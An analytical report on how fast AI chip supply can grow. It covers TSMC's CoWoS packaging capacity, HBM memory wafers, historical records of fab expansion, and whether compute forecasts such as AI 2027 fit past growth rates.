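The 2023 figure comes from Epoch AI, which projected growth of 134%, to 33,000–35,000, by the end of 2024. The ranges for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's later work on chip supply, which used them as benchmarks. The same ranges appear in a table in *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni posted at the end of 2024, when the 2025 figure was still a forecast. The 87% growth in 2025 may therefore still be a forecast rather than a count made afterwards.

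The projection for 2026 comes from institutional investors cited by TrendForce in June. Tom's Hardware's lower figure of just over 106,000 for 2026 is probably an average for the year. Investors cited in another TrendForce report expected capacity of about 1.3 million units in 2026, presumably wafers, which is about 108,000 a month. If Tom's Hardware's 2027 target of 227,000 is also an average, capacity would grow 114% that year, more than the table shows. TecnoAndroid's figure of 260,000 for the end of 2028 fits better with the table's lower growth rate.

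CoWoS capacity has grown faster than TSMC planned. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported the company's plan as of May 2024. Starting from 14,500 wafers a month, that growth would have given about 59,000 at the end of 2026, less than half the current projection. The December 2024 forecast of 90,000 was also too low. One exception was an October 2024 report on TechPowerUp, which expected 80,000 in 2025. But CoWoS capacity has mostly exceeded forecasts, whereas companies have usually built less wafer fab capacity than analysts expected. TSMC could add packaging lines quickly enough to respond to demand that appeared after it had made its plans.

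At its technology symposium in May 2026, TSMC gave a growth rate for its CoWoS capacity from 2022 to 2027. TrendForce reports the rate as more than 80% a year, and Taipei Times reports it as 90%. Over five years, growth of 80% a year would multiply capacity by 19, and 90% would multiply it by 25. The lower rate is probably right, because Borecraft also gives 80% for CoWoS and gives 90% for SoIC, a separate TSMC process that stacks chips directly on top of each other.

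Much of this growth had not yet happened when TSMC announced it. If capacity reaches 200,000–227,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, growth of 80% a year implies a capacity of 11,000–12,000 in 2022. TSMC had added only about 30% of the five-year increase by the end of 2025, and roughly 40% will still be planned at the end of 2026. The 80% rate therefore combines three years of estimated growth, one nearly complete year and a target for 2027.

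Other companies are adding similar capacity. The investors cited by TrendForce expected outside packaging firms to contribute 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Intel offers a competing process, EMIB-T, which connects chips through small bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid forecast EMIB-T capacity equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028.

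Packages are getting larger, so the number of finished packages grows more slowly than the number of wafers. Package size is usually given in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. If capacity rose from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers a month while every package went from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles, the number of packages would rise by about 1%. Computing output would still grow, because each package would hold more processors or memory. Most customers will not move to the largest size immediately, but a forecast that assumes today's number of packages per wafer will still overestimate the number of packages.

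### HBM and the wafers it takes from other memory

In 2024 Epoch AI reported that HBM volume was expected to double or triple that year, and that much of the increase would come from reallocated DRAM capacity. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. This 2.7-fold increase reflects any changes in price and in the kind of HBM they bought, as well as any change in volume.

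Estimates of HBM capacity in wafers are available for the three main producers, though for different dates.

| Company | Earlier HBM capacity (wpm) | Later HBM capacity (wpm) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 170,000 (around the end of 2025) | 250,000 (end of 2026) | 47% |
| Micron | 40,000–50,000 (2025) | up to 100,000–110,000 (end of 2026) | up to 120–150% |
| SK hynix | about 165,000 (mid-2026) | about 220,000 (2027) | 33% |

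The first row comes from *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026) and apparently refers to Samsung alone. The second comes from *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026), a Korean report that Micron plans to add up to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026. Tech Times reports that SK hynix has a DRAM capacity of 550,000 wafers a month and that HBM's share of it is 30%, approaching 40% by 2027. The third row is calculated from these figures, assuming total capacity doesn't change. Micron is growing fastest, from the smallest base.

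HBM output measured in bits can grow much faster than wafer capacity. An analyst at KB Securities quoted by Lee expected Samsung's HBM shipments to triple in 2026, to 11.2 billion gigabits, while its HBM capacity rose by about half. For that to happen, output per wafer of installed capacity would have to double, which Samsung could achieve through fuller use of its lines, better yields and denser chips. Fuller use probably matters a good deal, since the analyst expected the company to recover from a market share of only 16% in 2025, and such a recovery can happen only once.

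Growth should be slower in 2027. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, citing a report in Business Times, gives Samsung's HBM shipments as 12 billion units in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027, and SK hynix's as 18 billion and 24 billion. Megaobzor calls the units gigabytes, but they must be gigabits to agree with the KB Securities figure. The two companies' combined shipments would rise by 47%.

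Wafers used for HBM could otherwise produce far more bits of ordinary memory. Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, said in August 2026 that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5, the standard computer memory, for the same number of bits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), he attributed this to the many parallel data paths that give HBM its speed, and said the gap was growing. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives a ratio of three to four.

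SK hynix may raise HBM's share of its DRAM wafers from 30% to 40%. If a company did this with a fixed number of wafers, and HBM needed three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, its HBM output would rise by 33%, its output of other DRAM would fall by 14%, and its total output of bits would fall by 8%. Denser chips would offset some or all of that loss.

The market has already reacted, with contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly tripling in the first half of 2026. They rose by 90–95% in the first quarter and by another 58–63% in the second, which makes it more expensive to move further capacity to HBM. In August, HBM sold for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. Because it takes three times the wafer area per bit, it earned about 1.7 times as much revenue per wafer, before the cost of the extra manufacturing steps. That advantage would shrink if ordinary DRAM became scarcer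 still, unless HBM prices also rose. TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise by 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, according to Sean. HBM revenue could therefore more than double that year without any increase in output.

### Why total memory capacity is almost flat

SEMI (2026) expects the world's 300mm memory capacity (DRAM and NAND flash) to grow about 2.4%, from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Because both figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Spending on equipment is growing quickly over the same period.

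| 300mm memory fabs | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment spending | $52 billion (+29%) | $57 billion (+11%) |
| DRAM equipment spending | $37 billion (+29%) | – |
| NAND equipment spending | $14 billion (+28%) | – |
| Installed capacity | 4.1 million wpm | 4.2 million wpm (+2%) |

SEMI attributes the modest growth in capacity to technology migration and process complexity. Conversions to newer nodes reduce the number of wafers that existing machines can process. If conversions cut the industry's memory capacity by 5% in a year, or 205,000 wafers a month, the industry would have to equip lines for 305,000 wafers a month to end the year with a net gain of 100,000. Machines for HBM's extra steps add no wafer starts because they work on wafers that the fab has already started.

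Timing also contributes, because new fabs under way at Samsung and SK hynix can add little to capacity in 2027, however much the companies spend. Samsung began building its P5 fab in Pyeongtaek in November 2025 and plans to open it in 2028. SK hynix will begin installing equipment at its new site in Yongin in February 2027.

The Business Times report relayed by Megaobzor gives a faster forecast, saying the supply of memory wafers may increase by about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028. SEMI's figure looks low beside companies' plans, since CXMT alone intends to add about 100,000 wafers a month between mid-2026 and 2027. Either conversions will remove a similar amount of capacity elsewhere or SEMI expects some projects to be late. Even 12% growth would be much slower than HBM's, so reallocation and denser chips would still have to supply much of the difference.

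### Where the growth in AI computing power came from

AI computing power has grown faster than either CoWoS or HBM capacity because processors have become better as well as more numerous. Epoch AI estimates that computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a trend to the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents.

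That average includes an exceptional year. In October 2026 Epoch AI put growth at about 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the later rate, the total doubles every nine months instead of every seven. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

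Epoch's sales data allow an estimate of how much each factor in the output formula contributed. Nvidia has the longest record and accounts for over 60% of the total. In the third quarter of 2022 it sold about 221,000 AI processors, nearly all of them A100s, the model before the H100. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold 1.03 million, mostly of the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300). The number of processors rose 4.7-fold. Their combined computing power rose 32-fold, or 3.2-fold a year, which is close to the industry's rate.

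Nvidia sold about 8.7 times as many dies in the later quarter. Counting processors would be misleading because a Blackwell processor contains two large dies, while an A100 or H100 contains one. All these dies are close to the maximum printable size, so their number is a reasonable measure of the silicon area used. The remaining 3.7-fold increase came from better performance per die.

More dies can come from additional fab capacity, a larger share of existing capacity, or higher utilisation and yields. No source gives yearly leading-edge capacity for the whole period, so the table uses an assumed growth rate of 15% a year, the rate SEMI forecast for 7nm and below in 2025.

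| Source of Nvidia's growth, Q3 2022 to Q3 2025 | Total increase | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More leading-edge wafer capacity (assumed) | 1.5× | 1.15× | 12% |
| Larger share of wafers, fuller use, higher yields | 5.7× | 1.79× | 50% |
| Better performance per die | 3.7× | 1.55× | 38% |
| Computing power sold | 32× | 3.18× | 100% |

(The factors multiply, so the last column divides up the logarithm of the total.)

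The result does not depend much on the assumed growth rate of capacity. The second factor would be 6.9 if capacity grew by 8% a year and 5.0 if it grew by 20%. Epoch's data do not separate reallocation from utilisation and yield, but neither utilisation nor yield could plausibly have risen more than fivefold, so most of the second factor must be reallocation. New wafer capacity contributed least. By contrast, TSMC built most of its CoWoS packaging capacity during these years, and the extra dies would have been useless without it.

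Later in the period, the number of processors sold was a poor measure of growth in computing power. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of processors Nvidia sold fell by 3%, but their total computing power rose 2.9-fold. The number of dies rose 1.8-fold as two-die processors replaced single-die ones. Performance per die rose 1.6-fold, partly because Nvidia almost stopped selling the H20, a slower processor for China.

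Excluding such effects, recent gains per die have been smaller than the three-year average suggests. By Epoch's conversion rates, an H100 equals 3.2 A100s, but a B200 equals only 2.5 H100s. Since the B200 has two dies, each is 26% more powerful than the H100's single die. Most of the improvement from the H100 to the B200 came from using twice as much silicon, which requires more wafers and more packaging. Rubin uses the newer N3 process and may bring a larger gain per die, but N3 wafers are also scarce.

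### How long growth of 80–150% a year can last

TSMC's CoWoS capacity could grow by about 150% in 2024 because that required only about 23,000 more wafers a month. In 2026 TSMC is adding some 60,000 wafers a month, which is growth of 86%. To grow by 80% again in 2028, from the 200,000–227,000 planned for the end of 2027, it would have to add 160,000–180,000 in one year. Press reports suggest it will add 33,000–60,000 that year.

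If CoWoS capacity nevertheless grew by 80% a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 1.36 million wafers a month four years later, almost as many as all of TSMC's fabs can start today. Today's fab capacity is not a physical limit on CoWoS, because TSMC can build more interposer lines, but growth on this scale would require enough processors and memory to put on the interposers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity is harder to expand than advanced packaging capacity. According to Sreeramaneni, memory makes up around 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPUs, about eight times the area of the GPU dies. SK hynix already uses 30% of its DRAM wafers for HBM. If it increased HBM wafers by 80% a year only by reallocating them from other DRAM, it would have none left for other DRAM after about two years.

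New memory fabs will open too slowly to support that rate. Tech Times reports that SK hynix has told suppliers its first Yongin fab will have six clean rooms, each able to process 60,000 wafers a month. They will open six months apart until the first half of 2030, adding 120,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. If SK hynix used all of it for HBM, its HBM capacity, now about 220,000 wafers a month, would grow by 55% in the first year, 35% in the second and 26% in the third. Equipment suppliers warned that late delivery of a single type of machine could hold up a whole phase.

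Blackwell processors reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, so the same test equipment handles fewer packages. CoWoS yields are already 98%, according to Taipei Times, so improving them would add almost no output. Investors estimated in June that CoWoS supply was about 20% below demand and that the gap would narrow to 10% by the end of 2026, though TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Closing the gap would give only a one-time increase in supply.

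CoWoS capacity could plausibly grow by 80% again in 2027 if TSMC meets the higher of its reported targets. HBM shipments are forecast to grow by 47% that year, which suggests that memory will not keep up. Reported plans suggest that both will grow by about 15–55% a year from 2028. This is towards the lower end of the 30–100% annual growth in AI processor production that Epoch AI projected in 2024 for the period through 2030.

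## What the fastest expansions have in common

World wafer capacity has never grown by more than about 18% in any year with data, while capacity at some companies and for some products has more than doubled. The table compares the main expansions, with wafer capacity given in 200mm-equivalent wafers per month to make the figures comparable.

| Case | Unit | Starting base | Best single year | Best multiyear rate | Status | What ended it |
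|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2016–2021 | Wafers | 14.9 million | 8.5% (2021) | 6.3% a year (5 years) | Measured | Weak demand in 2023 |
| World, 2004–2007 | Wafers | 6.4 million | about 16% (to Q3 2007) | 13% a year (3 years) | Measured | Oversupply, then recession |
| World, below 120nm | Wafers | 2.7 million | 49% (to Q3 2007) | – | Measured | Recession |
| China, 2018–2021 | Wafers | 2.2 million | 21% (2020) | 17% a year (3 years) | 2021 is a forecast | Continuing at 12–15% |
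| World, 7nm and below, 2024–2028 | Wafers | 1.9 million | 18% (2026) | 14% a year (4 years) | Forecast | Continuing |
| TSMC, 2014–2018 | Wafers | 1.5 million | – | 10–12% a year (4 years) | 2018 is a company estimate | Unclear; flat until 2020 |
| SMIC, 2022–2025 | Wafers | 714,000 | 18% (2024) | 14% a year (3 years) | Measured | Continuing, more slowly |
| Micron, HBM | Wafers | about 100,000 | up to 120–150% (2026) | – | Plan | Continuing |
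| CXMT, 2020–2026 | Wafers | 90,000 | about 100% (2024, output) | 44% a year (6 years) | Estimates; 2026 is a forecast | Continuing |
| TSMC, CoWoS, 2023–2026 | Packaging wafers | 33,000 | 159% (2024) | 108% a year (3 years) | Estimates; 2026 is a projection | Continuing |
| Samsung, 1982–1985 | Wafers | 2,100 | 178% (1983) | 147% a year (3 years) | Measured | Slump of 1985 |
| TSMC, N2 family, 2026–2028 | Wafers | Unpublished | over 100% (2027) | 70% a year (2 years) | Company plan | Continuing |
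| United States, 1994–1999 | Quality-adjusted index | – | 70% (1998) | 54% a year (5 years) | Measured, often revised | Slump of 2001 |
| Japan, memory, 1982–1984 | Chips made | 311 million a year | 138% (1983) | 92% a year (2 years) | Measured | Slump of 1985 |
| Samsung, memory, 1988–1993 | Sales | 5.6% of world market | – | about 32% a year (5 years) | Estimate | Glut of 1996 |

Estimates of the world record differ slightly. The 16% comes from the SICAS survey, which covered integrated circuits. SEMI counts more kinds of chips, and its *A Changing Picture for Fab Investments and Capex* (2008) gives growth of 17% in 2007. CIOL (2008), also using SEMI's data, gives 18%.

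### Base size

The three expansions that started from fewer than 100,000 wafers a month and lasted several years grew by 44% to 147% a year. Those that started from more than 700,000 grew by 6% to 17%. Among those that started above 700,000, starting capacity explains much less of the difference in growth rates. China's capacity grew faster than TSMC's or SMIC's from a larger base than either, and world capacity grew about as fast in 2004–2007 as SMIC's did in 2022–2025.

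The ranking nearly reverses if the cases are compared by the number of wafers they added.

| Case | Growth per year | Average yearly addition (wpm, 200mm equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 1982–1985 | 147% | 10,000 |
| CXMT, 2020–2026 | 44% | 116,000 |
| SMIC, 2022–2025 | 14% | 115,000 |
| China, 2018–2021 | 17% | 470,000 |
| World, 2004–2007 | 13% | 940,000 |
| World, 2016–2021 | 6.3% | 1.06 million |

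The growth rate is the capacity added in a year divided by the existing capacity, so a company that adds the same amount of capacity every year grows more slowly each year. To keep growing at 50%, it must increase its yearly addition by 50% each year. A small company can do this for some time by buying a larger share of the machines that equipment makers already produce. The industry as a whole already buys all of those machines, so it can sustain a high growth rate only if equipment makers expand at that rate or sell machines that process more wafers.

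### Peak years and longer periods

In every case where the table gives both, average growth over several years was lower than growth in the best single year, as expected, since an average can't exceed its highest value. Three-year rates were between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the best year's rate for world capacity in the 2000s, American quality-adjusted capacity, Samsung, China, SMIC and CoWoS. Five-year rates, available only for world capacity and American quality-adjusted capacity, were 70 to 80% of the best year's rate.

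The difference compounds over five years. At 16% a year, world capacity would grow 2.1-fold in that time, but in the five years to its 2008 peak it grew by about 11% a year, or 1.7-fold. If American quality-adjusted capacity repeated its best year five times, it would grow 14-fold, whereas the Federal Reserve's index rose 8.7-fold over five years.

### New products and reallocated capacity

Most of the rates above 40% belong to a company, node or product that had only recently entered production. This was also true of the leading edge in the 2000s. Semiconductor Digest reported that total capacity grew by 9.4% in 2004, while capacity for processes below 160nm grew by 45.7%. Three years later, capacity below 120nm was growing at a rate similar to the latter.

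SEMI forecasts slower growth, 14% a year, for 7nm and below, but its category includes older processes than SICAS's leading-edge category did. SICAS moved its threshold as the technology advanced, so its leading-edge figure always covered only recent processes. SEMI's category now contains four generations of TSMC's nodes, and the older ones are no longer growing quickly.

A product can outgrow total capacity only until it has taken all of it. If a product uses a share *s* of all wafers and grows at rate *p* while total capacity grows at rate *g*, the time until it uses every wafer is:

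Years = ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln((1 + *p*) ÷ (1 + *g*))

Suppose total capacity grows by 15% a year and wafers for one product by 60%. Starting from a 5% share, the product could grow at that rate for nine years before it used all the capacity. From a 30% share it could do so for less than four, and in practice it would slow down earlier because other customers would pay to keep some wafers.

Two cases do not fit the pattern. Japanese companies already made hundreds of millions of memory chips a year when their output started to double, though better yields and fuller use of existing lines probably helped. American quality-adjusted capacity grew by more than 50% a year from a large base because each wafer came to hold better chips.

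### Booms and oversupply

Excess capacity followed every completed boom in the table. The booms are not independent cases, since the 1985 slump hit both Japan and Samsung. The five slumps began in 1985, 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2023.

Overbuilding contributed more to some of these slumps than to others. It was the main cause in 1996, when customers kept buying more chips while prices fell. The slump of 2008–2009 coincided with a global recession, but there were signs of too much capacity well before it. At the end of 2006, according to Semiconductor Digest, capacity was 15.2% higher than a year earlier, while wafer starts were only 8.5% higher. Utilisation had fallen to 86.4%. Companies kept building, and when demand collapsed, utilisation fell from 89.7% in early 2008 to 55.6% a year later, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Reversal of fortunes*.

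Knometa Research (2022) noted that a correction had usually followed when companies spent a very high share of chip revenue on fabs and equipment. It put the share at 25% in 2021, the highest since 2001, but thought strong demand made that year different. Utilisation then fell sharply in 2023.

By this measure, the present boom looks restrained. SEMI expects companies to spend $149 billion on equipment for 300mm fabs in 2026 and $47.5 billion on construction, while Gartner expects chip revenue of $1,555 billion, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). Together, the spending would equal 12.6% of revenue, down from about 19% in 2025. Including spending on older fabs and packaging would raise both percentages somewhat.

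The ratio fell because memory became expensive. Gartner expects memory revenue to rise from $220 billion to $837 billion in one year. If memory revenue returned to its 2025 level and nothing else changed, the same spending would be 21% of revenue. Chipmakers can afford their investment at current prices, but the low ratio gives them little protection if prices fall.

### What set the pace

Whether past growth rates were close to the maximum possible depends on what held the companies back. If it was a lack of demand, the industry could have grown faster.

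Japan's boom ended because demand weakened. When Hitachi cut its capital spending in 1985, an official told the Los Angeles Times (1985), "If we thought the capacity was needed, we'd be building it." *Japanese rein in chip output* reported that in late 1987, although the market was recovering, the major chipmakers still did not plan to repeat the spending increases of 1984–1985. Companies could raise investment quickly when they wanted to. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Chip Makers Plan Major Outlays* reported that Matsushita's chip subsidiary planned to increase its spending from $176 million to $416 million in the year to March 1989.

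Finance mattered more in the early 1990s. Japan bought almost 44% less chipmaking equipment in 1992 than in 1990, a drop that Burggraaf calls a crucial reason for the DRAM shortage of 1994 and 1995. Japanese chipmakers had old bonds to repay while the country's banks were in crisis, and were reluctant to borrow from banks outside their own industrial groups, according to VLSI Research (2012). Samsung, by contrast, could get money from its conglomerate and the conglomerate's lenders. Access to money can therefore determine which companies expand, even when machines are available.

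The record growth of 2006–2007 is the best evidence that the industry could once have expanded faster than it did. Companies added capacity at 16% a year even though utilisation across the industry was mostly below 90%, the level that had traditionally prompted them to invest in new capacity. Growth was faster where demand was stronger. Foundries increased their capacity by 16.4% in two quarters of 2007, according to Semiconductor Digest, and their utilisation still rose to 94.2%.

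Supply constrained growth in 2021–2022, when capacity grew less than 9% a year despite high prices, full order books and government subsidies. Equipment took up to fourteen months to arrive, and new buildings took longer. But two years is too short to measure how fast the industry can grow with sustained effort, because a fab begun in response to the shortage would have opened near the end of the shortage or after it.

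The same constraint applies in 2026. Gartner expects the industry's revenue to rise by almost $750 billion while spending on 300mm equipment rises by about $35 billion, so finance is not the main problem for the industry as a whole. TSMC invests less than two-thirds of the cash its operations generate. Its fabs for 2027 and 2028 are already under construction, so spending more would mainly raise output after 2028.

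Equipment makers have increased deliveries quickly. They billed customers for $48.84 billion of equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier and 21% more than in the previous quarter, according to SEMI (2026). Some of this increase reflects more complex and expensive machines rather than a larger number of them. Longer delivery times suggest that orders are growing even faster than deliveries.

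Skilled staff are the hardest factor to assess. Hyundai's low yields in the 1980s show that a company without experience can build a fab and get few good chips from it. But the histories of these booms give no staffing figures, and none identifies a shortage of engineers as the main reason growth stopped.

The rates before 2008 therefore seem to reflect how much companies chose to build rather than the most they could have built. The rates since 2020 are closer to a limit on supply, but only over the two or three years it takes to open a new fab. Over longer periods, growth probably depends more on companies' willingness to risk another glut.

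### Whether the present boom could break the record

SEMI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of spending on 300mm fab equipment. The table combines figures from SEMI (2025), SEMI (2026) and Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Figures for some years are calculated from SEMI's growth rates and totals.

| Spending in | Forecast of October 2025 | Forecast of April 2026 | Forecast of October 2026 |
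|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $116 billion | $133 billion | $149 billion |
| 2027 | $120 billion | $151 billion | $173 billion |
| 2028 | $138 billion | $155 billion | $194 billion |
| 2029 | – | $172 billion | $227 billion |

Later data suggest spending is still exceeding expectations. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast sales of $165.9 billion in 2026 for all chipmaking equipment, including test and packaging machines. Each of the first three quarters set a record, so their combined sales must be at least $123 billion. Fourth-quarter sales would have to fall by about 12% from the third quarter for the year's total to be as low as SEMI forecast.

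The number of new fabs is also rising. SEMI expects 13 new 300mm fabs or production lines to start operating or ship their first wafers in 2026, and 23 in 2027, but these are unlikely to produce record percentage growth. If each of the 23 were designed for 50,000 wafers a month and all reached full output in 2027, they would add 1.15 million wafers a month to a 300mm capacity of about 9.7 million, or 12%. In practice, a new fab takes one to two years to reach full output, and conversions to newer nodes will reduce wafer capacity elsewhere.

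SEMI itself projects slower growth, with 300mm capacity rising by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. Because capacity for smaller wafers is growing more slowly, SEMI expects total capacity to grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) projects that spending on 200mm equipment will fall every year from 2027 to 2029. For total capacity to match its record growth of 16%, 300mm capacity would have to grow by more than 20% in a year.

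The boom could break a different record, for the most capacity added in one year. Growth of 8% in 2027 would add capacity for about 780,000 300mm wafers a month, equal in area to 1.75 million 200mm wafers. That is almost twice the average yearly addition of 2004–2007 and somewhat more than the industry added in 2021, although the counts cover different kinds of fabs.

There is less sign of further acceleration after 2027. SEMI expects work to begin on 20 new fabs or lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports that SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026–2030, an average of about 18 a year. Companies may yet announce more for the later years. They are also spending more on each project. SEMI expects construction spending on 300mm fabs to rise from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $68.4 billion in 2028.

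SEMI forecasts an unusually long boom in equipment spending, with double-digit growth for four consecutive years and then a fall of only 6% in 2030. Since 1993, total capital spending has grown at double-digit rates for at most three years in a row, and it fell by far more in 2001, 2008 and 2009.

### Why spending growth overstates capacity growth

Growth in spending is best compared with growth in yearly capacity additions, because total capacity accumulates over many years. SEMI's 300mm projections show how much the choice of measure matters.

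| Year | Equipment spending | Change | Capacity growth | Capacity added (300mm wpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $149 billion | +31% | 7% | 640,000 |
| 2027 | $173 billion | +16% | about 8% | 780,000 |
| 2028 | $194 billion | +12% | about 8% | 840,000 |
| 2029 | $227 billion | +18% | about 8% | 910,000 |

(The last column assumes capacity of 9.1 million wafers a month at the end of 2025.)

Between 2026 and 2029, yearly spending rises by 52% and yearly capacity additions by about 43%, so most of the extra money buys extra capacity. But capacity grows by only 8% a year because each addition joins a larger base. If spending did not increase after 2026, growth would gradually slow.

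This also gives a rough idea of what record growth would cost. In 2027 the industry would spend about $222,000 on equipment for each wafer per month of net new capacity. At that price, doubling the growth of 300mm capacity to 16% would take $346 billion that year instead of $173 billion. This estimate may be too high, because part of the budget pays for upgrades that companies would make anyway. If upgrades account for two-fifths of the $173 billion, doubling the additions would take about $277 billion. Both estimates leave out buildings and assume that equipment makers could deliver in time.

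Other spending adds no wafer capacity. Test and packaging machines account for 13% of the equipment sales that SEMI forecasts for 2026, and upgrades to existing fabs, especially in memory, account for a further share.

SEMI's revisions also show a weak link between spending and capacity. Between October 2025 and October 2026, SEMI raised its forecast of 2028 spending by 40%. Its forecast of 300mm capacity changed much less. In June 2025 it expected capacity to grow by 7% a year until 2028, and it now expects about 8% a year from 2027, which would add only about 2% to capacity by the end of 2028.

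Silicon shipments are growing faster than manufacturing capacity. Suppliers shipped 13.4% more silicon by area in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026). Fuller use of existing lines and restocking could explain much of the difference. Some of the wafers were also used to support or connect chips in bonding and advanced packaging.

### Statistical cautions

The table has fifteen rows but far fewer independent observations, because several rows describe parts of the same boom. World capacity has gone through only about four large investment booms since the early 1990s, which is too few to rule out a new record. If the present boom were a fifth draw from the same distribution, it would have a one-in-five chance of setting one. Today's larger capacity base lowers that chance, and the size of AI demand raises it.

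Most of the companies in the table succeeded. It includes Samsung and TSMC because they became large, and it omits companies that built fabs and then left the market, such as Mostek. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what a typical company can expect. This matters less for finding an upper limit, which depends on the fastest cases. The choice of starting and ending years also makes growth look faster, because the best three years usually begin just after a slump.

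Revisions have also changed which year had the fastest growth in American quality-adjusted capacity. In a Federal Reserve table from January 2001, which also covers related components, the fastest growth was 69.8% in 2000, rather than in 1995 or 1998. Growth in that table averaged 52% a year over the five years to 2000, close to the 54% in the comparison table.

Seven rows depend at least partly on forecasts or plans, which can be wrong even about the direction of change. In October 2008, after the financial crisis had begun, SEMI expected world capacity to grow by about 6% in 2009, and at the end of that month it expected 3 to 5%, as CIOL reported. Capacity instead fell by 6% in 2009. Company leaders have also misjudged demand. In 2000 TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, considered continued strong growth in the chip market nearly certain, according to Design & Reuse, but within a year more than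 half of TSMC's capacity was idle.

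## Comparing AI scenarios with the historical record

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which one company has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its supply forecast has total AI computing power growing 125% a year (2.25-fold), twice the best three-year rate in the Federal Reserve's quality-adjusted index. Yet it assumes that leading-edge fabs will expand by only about 15% a year, close to what SEMI expects for 7nm and below. The difference comes from better chips and from wafers diverted from other products. The forecast therefore conflicts with the historical record only if the same growth rate continues after AI chips have taken most of those wafers.

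### From computing power to wafers

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The stock includes chips made in earlier years, so it can grow even when annual production does not. Dean expects manufacturers to produce 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If they produced another 60 million in 2028, the stock would grow by 60% with no growth in production. Manufacturing capacity should therefore be compared with annual production rather than with the stock.

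| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power produced (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 | 129% |
| Chip area produced (million H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 66% |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 | 39% |

The next step is to divide growth in computing power by growth in performance per unit of silicon, since the latter requires no additional wafers. Performance per processor would overstate this improvement because newer processors can also contain more silicon. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin processor to have six times the computing power of an H100 but 2.4 times as much silicon, or 2.5 times the computing power per unit of silicon. Over three years, that is growth of about 35% a year, the long-term trend Dean uses.

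Dividing 2.25 by 1.35 gives growth in chip area of about 65% a year. This result depends heavily on performance per unit of silicon continuing to improve by 35% a year. If it improved by only 20%, chip area would have to grow by almost 90% a year. Slower improvement is plausible, since each of the two dies in Nvidia's B200 is only 26% more powerful than an H100.

Epoch AI assumes that one wafer yields 28 working H100 dies. At that yield, Dean's forecast requires about 200,000 wafers in 2024 and 890,000 in 2027 (74,000 a month).

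Some of these wafers can come from existing capacity. If total fab capacity grows by 15% a year and AI chips need 65% more wafers each year, AI's share of wafers has to rise by 43% a year (1.65 ÷ 1.15 = 1.43). Dean also expects the leading AI company to use a growing share of the world's AI chips, which requires no additional production.

| Source of growth, end of 2024 to end of 2027 | Increase per year | Total increase |
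|---|---|---|
| Better performance per unit of silicon | 1.35× | 2.5× |
| New leading-edge wafer capacity | 1.15× | 1.5× |
| Larger share of wafers for AI chips | 1.43× | 3.0× |
| Larger share of AI chips for the leading company | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Computing power of the leading company | 3.3× | 37× |

(Dean rounds the result to 3.4-fold a year and 40-fold in total.)

New wafer capacity contributes least to the forecast growth. If fabs added no capacity for three years, the forecast could still come true, but AI's share of wafers would have to rise 4.5-fold instead of threefold.

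### The supply limits behind the forecasts

Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than wafers, to limit production until the end of 2027. In the forecast, the raw capacity of both doubles every year. The forecast divides that growth factor by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which leaves growth of roughly 65% a year. CoWoS packaging capacity has grown nearly that fast. Estimates for 2025 imply raw growth of 87%, or 56% after the same adjustment.

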